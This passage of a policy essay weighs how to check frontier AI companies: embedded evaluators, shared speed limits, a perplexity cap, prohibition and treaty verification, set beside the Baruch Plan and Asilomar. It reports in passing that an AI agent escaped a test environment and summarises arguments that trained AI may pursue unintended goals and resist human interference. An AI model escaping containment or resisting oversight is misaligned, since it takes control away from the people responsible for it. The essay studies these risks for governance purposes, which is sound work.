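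Karpf expects this to happen through ordinary careers. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who sits beside those employees, analyses the same data with the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply to join them. Matching Anthropic's pay would require money from people who are deeply invested in the company. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

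He also cites a harsher critic, Gyges (2026), who answers "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. It accepts no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic can also throw METR out. Gyges considers this the least of the four problems, but it is probably the worst for a leader who claims to have accepted a check.

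Karpf's two examples do not quite fit his conclusion. The law required Enron to have an auditor, so Andersen had legal force behind it. But Enron chose the firm and paid it $52 million in 2000, about half of it for consulting. Bank supervisors are government employees with strong legal powers, and they can still be too deferential. A review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York after the 2008 crisis found that its staff often gave way to the banks they supervised. Carmen Segarra, one of its examiners inside Goldman Sachs, lost her job in 2012 and said it was because she had refused to soften a finding. The New York Fed denied this, and the courts dismissed her lawsuit. A legal mandate forces a company to accept oversight, but the overseers' independence also depends on who chooses and pays them and where they hope to work next.

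The best reply to Karpf is that METR has not so far behaved like a captured auditor. METR's critical review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report found that the company had summarised a staff survey in a way that counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence. It also has no fee to lose, whereas Andersen could lose $52 million a year by criticising Enron. The companies' right to review METR's work has sometimes affected only details. After one review of OpenAI's methods, METR (2025) disclosed that it had removed a reference to a confidential draft at the company's request and had left its conclusions unchanged.

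Publishing evidence also helps protect evaluators from capture by the companies they assess. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge them. A company would then find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. This is a good safeguard in principle, but it works only for the evidence that companies allow to be published. In the October assessment, that was too little for outsiders to check METR's judgement fully.

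Amodei could add that he does not want the arrangement to stay voluntary. In September he called on governments to require the same of Anthropic's competitors, and in November he made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. Karpf replies that Amodei tends to ask for the rules that suit Anthropic. That is a reason to have somebody else write the law, but not to reject the idea. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes deep access for auditors as already becoming a legal obligation, and points to an Illinois act, SB 315.

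Karpf's prediction about capture may still come true, but METR's record over the past year or so counts against it. He is right about authority, because an honest evaluator with no power can tell the world that a company is being reckless but can't make it stop.

### Power on loan

A leader who has given someone else power can usually limit it without openly taking it back. OpenAI could narrow Apollo's work by setting its scope. Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, though METR got more access than it had expected. Evaluators know this and may ask for less or soften their criticism so that the company will invite them back. Readers of the published report cannot see requests the evaluator decided not to make.

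When someone openly uses a power over the leader, the people around the leader can decide who wins. Employees can leave, investors can fund a rival, and customers who depend on the next model will want it on time. People who argue for control usually count a leader's popularity with staff as an advantage, since it helps attract careful people, but it also makes the leader harder to remove. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used the threat of leaving to bring Altman back, though they could have used the same threat to demand more caution from him.

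A check that a leader can remove may still do good for years, and removing it publicly would do some harm to the leader's reputation. But a promise to accept oversight is much better evidence of good faith if the leader cannot easily choose, defund or dismiss the overseer. The leader can help by asking for a law that would bind the company even if its leaders later changed their minds. Anthropic has committed to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence, EconoTimes reports. The key detail will be whether evaluators could keep working inside the company after Anthropic had asked them to leave.

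## Handing control to shared limits

A company that fears a technology can give up control to a limit that also binds its rivals, or to an authority that no competitor owns. The argument for control leaves out these options, since it is only that a careless company would take the careful one's place. In the worked example, the newcomer's joining lowered the risk from 20% to 17%, before any race effect. A limit that cut every builder's risk by a quarter would lower it to 15%, with or without the newcomer. Getting the builders to accept such a limit is difficult, and the first serious attempt failed.

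### The Baruch Plan

Early in 1946 Dean Acheson, the American under-secretary of state, chaired a committee on how countries might control atomic energy together. Five consultants did most of the work. David Lilienthal, who ran the government's dams and power stations in the Tennessee Valley, led them, and Oppenheimer taught the others the physics.

The consultants did not trust inspection. If countries kept their own uranium plants and promised to make only electricity, inspectors would have to work out what the owners intended, and good engineers would not want to spend their careers as policemen. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published in March, therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. It would control the world's uranium, run every plant that could make material for bombs, and license safer work, such as making isotopes for hospitals, to individual countries.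 Any national uranium plant would be a violation, whatever it was for. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that if a government seized the ones on its soil, other countries would be alerted and still have the plants on theirs.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Lilienthal wrote in his diary that the news made him quite sick. Baruch kept the proposed authority but added punishments for violators, and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. He spoke on 14 June, and Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union five days later.

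| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first | Working international controls | A ban, with all bombs destroyed within three months |
| Who prevents cheating | An authority that runs the dangerous plants | Each government, under its own laws |
| Can a great power veto punishment? | No | Yes |

The United States would keep its bombs, and could go on making them, until the controls worked. American officials saw the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe and did not want to give it up for an untried system. To Soviet leaders, the timetable looked like a trap. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium deposits and admit foreign managers at the start, while the United States would give up its weapons at the end. If the plan collapsed halfway, only the United States would have bombs and know how to make them. Countries friendly to the United States would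 also probably hold a majority in the authority.

In July, during the talks, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. Soviet physicists started their first reactor on Christmas Day. At the end of December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan still faced a Soviet veto in the Security Council.

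Historians assign the blame differently. Gregg Herken, in *The Winning Weapon* (1980), stressed the American illusion that the monopoly would last. General Groves had thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four. Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither government would take the risks the other required. David Holloway, who used Soviet sources for *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought Stalin was determined to have his own bomb whatever the Americans offered. Given Holloway's evidence, a more tactful envoy would probably have failed too. But the United States never offered to give up anything important early, so we don't know how Stalin would have responded.

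### Why biologists could stop first

In 1974 biologists agreed on shared limits, which the two governments had been unable to do. Three years earlier Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he held off. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment, and as far as anyone knows, everybody did. One kind gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other spliced in DNA from animal viruses.

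The following February about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed on rules that matched the precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments needed sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them as years passed without the feared accidents.

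This was a much easier pause to organise. It covered a few experiments, lasted about seven months before the conference, and left biologists with plenty of other work. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and most depended on public grants that a funder could withdraw. The researchers themselves were the people most likely to catch something. Nobody was yet selling a product, since Genentech, the first well-known company to use the method, opened only in 1976. The researchers were ambitious, but Berg lost little by waiting, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 1980.

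The pause also did nothing to stop people who wanted dangerous organisms. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was setting up Biopreparat, which later used the new methods on germs.

In his September essay, Amodei says that a pause in AI made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two would be far more useful now. He may be right about the research, but Asilomar suggests that a field can stop most easily before it has anything to sell, and a pause in AI was already extremely expensive by the time it had, by his account, become useful.

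### What the companies proposed in 2026

Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the first step binds Anthropic without anyone else's agreement. That step doesn't slow anything down by itself, although Amodei calls it the key to verifying any later promise about speed. The steps that would limit speed across the industry depend on competitors and governments. In November Amodei turned part of the plan into an outline for legislation, which includes "speed limits" to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. Anthropic has begun following parts of the outline voluntarily, but its rivals have no duty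 to do the same.

OpenAI reached a similar position. In early September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and said he expected laboratories to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather give up superintelligence altogether than lose "humanity's control over its own future" by creating it.

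That is a striking sentence from the heads of a company founded to build AGI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that did not. Downes (2026), in a comment also headed *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is a little harsh, because Altman and Brockman do give a test for the first threshold, which is whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. But if each company applies that test to itself, the test has the same weakness as the promises each one has already made alone.

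Two months earlier, on 29 September, six of the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had joined Donald Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The signatories considered it "morally binding", and it left room for Congress to legislate later, according to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive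 order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

Controls, audits and board oversight can make a company more careful, but they don't limit what it may build. The Accord matters more as a starting point than as a limit. Amodei credits it with recommending steps like his own for the whole industry, and Altman cited the signatories' agreement to develop common safety standards when he asked them to discuss a shared measure of progress.

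### Choosing what to limit

OpenAI suggests measuring perplexity, which Altman and Brockman call their "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model reads text and gives a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(*P*), where *P* is the probability it gave to the piece that came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that gave the right piece a probability of one quarter every time would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always guessing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

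Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to using perplexity as a limit. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Developers measure perplexity after a model has learned to predict text but before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and carry out tasks, so a limit on perplexity would not restrict reinforcement learning.

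OpenAI's figures support him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A cap set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed most of what OpenAI released until the end of 2025. Mowshowitz also warns that scores depend on how a company divides text into pieces and what data it uses, which makes it hard to compare scores between companies. Requiring everyone to use the same test text would partly solve this problem.

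Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a cap could achieve. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of abilities rose about 52% as fast as among the best open models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the leading closed models behaved the same way, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress, so a year's progress would take about 23 months. The real effect would probably be smaller, because companies would move staff and computers to whatever the cap didn't cover. They would also do more of the kind of training that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed in 2026 for safety reasons.

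Even so, an extra eleven months would help safety researchers far more than the few weeks or months that any company's lead provides. Kaplan's objections show that a limit needs several measures, but not that the companies should wait for a perfect limit.

### The case for prohibition

Under all these proposals, companies would still build superintelligence at some speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody should build it. Developers grow a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, they write, rather than designing its goals, so it can perform well while pursuing goals its makers never intended. In their view, a superintelligence with such goals would take the resources people need to live and could stop them from interfering. Researchers could not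 learn from the first failure because nobody would be left to try again.

If this is right, the builder's character hardly matters. In the worked example, *r* and *m* become equal, so the term for the risk that control removes, *q*(*r* − *m*), is zero. A careful newcomer then adds the race effect without removing any risk. The only quantity worth changing is *p*, the chance that anyone builds the technology.

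Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that puts every large collection of AI chips under international monitoring. Nobody knows how many chips would be enough to cause a disaster, so they suggest a low threshold of about eight of the best chips of 2024. They would also ban research into more efficient AI methods. As a last resort, they want the treaty powers to be ready to destroy a data centre that breaks the rules.

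Other arguments for a ban require less certainty about doom. Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that AGI is not inevitable and sets out a way to prevent it. Governments would block systems that are general, autonomous and smarter than people, while developers kept making AI tools that people control, which would preserve some of the benefits. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than 100,000 other people signed it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says he offered it to the heads of the American frontier companies and none of them signed.

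In 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They gave up no authority by signing it. The 2025 statement would have let scientists and the public decide when they could proceed, which should have appealed to anyone who wanted control only because nobody else would stop. They may have had better reasons to refuse than a desire for control. The statement did not explain how to enforce a ban, and a chief executive who signed it might have bound only his own company. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, also expects AI to cure diseases quickly. If he is right, people would die because a ban delayed those cures.

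The case for prohibition is strongest if, as Evan Hubinger said of current research, no company has a plan for controlling superintelligence. Even people who don't share Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty could think that the builders should have to prove their case first. But bombing another country's data centre could start a war, so Yudkowsky and Soares are asking governments to accept a familiar danger to avoid one that many do not yet believe in.

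### Checking that others have stopped

A treaty on AI would have some advantages over the one Baruch wanted. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Training a frontier model takes a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city. Satellites can see such a data centre, so it is much easier to find than a germ laboratory.

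It is much harder to see what the computers inside are doing. The same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model at night. Lilienthal's consultants avoided this problem with uranium by giving the dangerous plants to the authority, so that nobody had to judge an owner's intentions. Yudkowsky and Soares take a similar approach. Under their treaty, a ninth unmonitored chip would be a violation whatever its owner was doing with it. Caps on capability are less simple because someone has to test the model. The evaluators now working inside companies could do that in the United States, but no Chinese or military laboratory has invited them in. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given ability with fewer chips, so less of the work will be visible unless a treaty keeps lowering its threshold.

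### Competition law

American companies may also break the law if they agree to slow down together. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals who jointly delay better products look very much like a cartel. Good motives may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its rule against engineers bidding against one another on price was justified because price competition led to shoddy and dangerous buildings. Encouragement from officials doesn't provide immunity either. In 1940 oil companies lost a case in which they argued that the government had known of and encouraged their scheme to support prices.

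Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Congress could remove this obstacle by granting an exemption or by imposing the limits itself. The president already has a narrower tool in the Defense Production Act, which can protect companies that make voluntary agreements under government supervision. Companies could also adopt the limits individually, as Pachocki suggests. This may be safer than signing a contract, although the legal risk would depend partly on what the rivals had told each other beforehand.

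Competition law therefore explains why companies have not made a private deal, but it is a poor reason for not having a law. A company that cites it should ask Congress for the exemption.

### China

The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the American leaders in early December, so a long American slowdown that China didn't join would probably give away the lead. In a paper on competition up to 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must stay ahead, and that America mainly needs to avoid squandering the advantage in computing power it already has. Amodei therefore wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that deny it the best chips.

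A Chinese official could fairly compare this with Baruch's timetable, because the United States would keep its advantage while asking the weaker side to open its laboratories. Amodei might answer that export controls help him to slow down, because a company with a longer lead has time to wait. Both points are reasonable, and having reasonable arguments on both sides was part of what made agreement so difficult in 1946.

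A cap on capability lets the country behind catch up. If every developer had to stop at one level for a year, Chinese companies at their present pace would reach that level in about three months, and the American lead would be gone. A speed limit that let everyone improve by the same amount each year would preserve the gap. The United States would therefore prefer the speed limit and China the cap, even if both governments wanted AI to slow down.

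The two countries made a small start in September by agreeing on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline doesn't limit the technology, but it gives officials some practice in sharing awkward facts with each other.

### When the alternative is a government

Some people who accept limits in principle still prefer a company's control to a government's. Amodei wrote in January that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", though Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he listed AI companies themselves as the next tier of risk. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* finds that his June essay treats the state as both a legitimate protector and a possible instrument of tyranny. The Pentagon's attempt to remove Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons gives some reason to fear state abuse in a democracy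 too.

Fear of tyranny is a stronger reason to oppose an authority that would own the technology than one that would only limit it. Whoever captured a single world or national laboratory would control AGI, and citizens could not turn to a competitor. A limit on everyone creates no such laboratory to capture. Enforcing a speed limit does not give a government the fastest car, provided the police obey the limit too. But a cap on AI that exempted armies and intelligence agencies would leave them with the most powerful AI in the country, which would be worse than no cap for someone who mainly fears tyranny.

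Private ownership does not keep governments out either. They can buy the models, write the contracts and pass laws to take what they want. A company may resist for a while, but like everyone else, it depends on courts and elections to protect it.

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI's leaders wrote that decisions about the most powerful systems must have strong public oversight, but admitted, "We don't yet know how to design such a mechanism". In November 2026 they said that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but again did not say how it should make that decision.

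### "I will stop when you do"

In 1946 the United States would give up its atomic bombs only once the Soviet Union had accepted controls, but the Soviet Union would not discuss controls until the Americans had given up their bombs. Even if both sincerely wanted a world without atomic weapons, each could wait forever for the other to act first. The AI companies' offers are similarly conditional. OpenAI argues that rules must be shared so that cautious laboratories are not left behind, and Amodei wants a slowdown that does not sacrifice the participants' commercial position. A company that promises to stop if others stop gives up nothing until they do, so an outsider cannot tell whether it wants an agreement or is confident there will never be one.

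Better checking makes such a promise easier to keep. In Katja Grace's game, holding back was the better choice only if the chance that the rival would build was below 20%. Suppose a player who holds back has some chance of catching the rival early enough to start building too, and so loses six units instead of ten. Holding back is then better at much higher levels of suspicion:

| Chance of catching the rival in time | Holding back is better if the chance that the rival builds is below |
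|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 56% |

If a player has an 80% chance of catching a rival who cheats, waiting is the better choice even if the player thinks the rival is as likely as not to cheat. (Waiting is better when the chance of cheating is below 1 ÷ (5 − 4*d*), where *d* is the chance of catching the rival.) Like Grace's figures, these are invented, and they assume that a player loses nothing by starting late, which is doubtful in AI. But they show why evaluators and chip monitoring are worth having before anyone has agreed to slow down.

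One side can also accept a limit temporarily before the others do. In June 1963 John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in August. An earlier moratorium had ended in 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed testing, but the United States had lost little because it could detect the tests and resume its own. The 1963 treaty succeeded partly because it covered only tests that each side could detect from a distance. The negotiators could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so they left those out, and the arms race continued underground. A cap on perplexity might similarly limit one part of AI development while the race continued in reinforcement learning.

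Treaties avoid the problem of who goes first by taking effect only when enough countries have joined. The number has to be chosen carefully. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed three nuclear powers and forty other countries, and it took effect in 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 has still not taken effect because it needs 44 named countries, and some have refused. An AI company could similarly promise to stop at a stated level once, say, four named rivals had made the same promise. The company would risk very little, and each rival that declined would have to explain why.

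The companies have already tried going first on a small scale. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment. The company said the pause came at "a real competitive cost". In November OpenAI published perplexity scores that laboratories normally keep secret, knowing they would help competitors, and Anthropic published its own within two weeks. Neither company has yet named a score at which it would stop.
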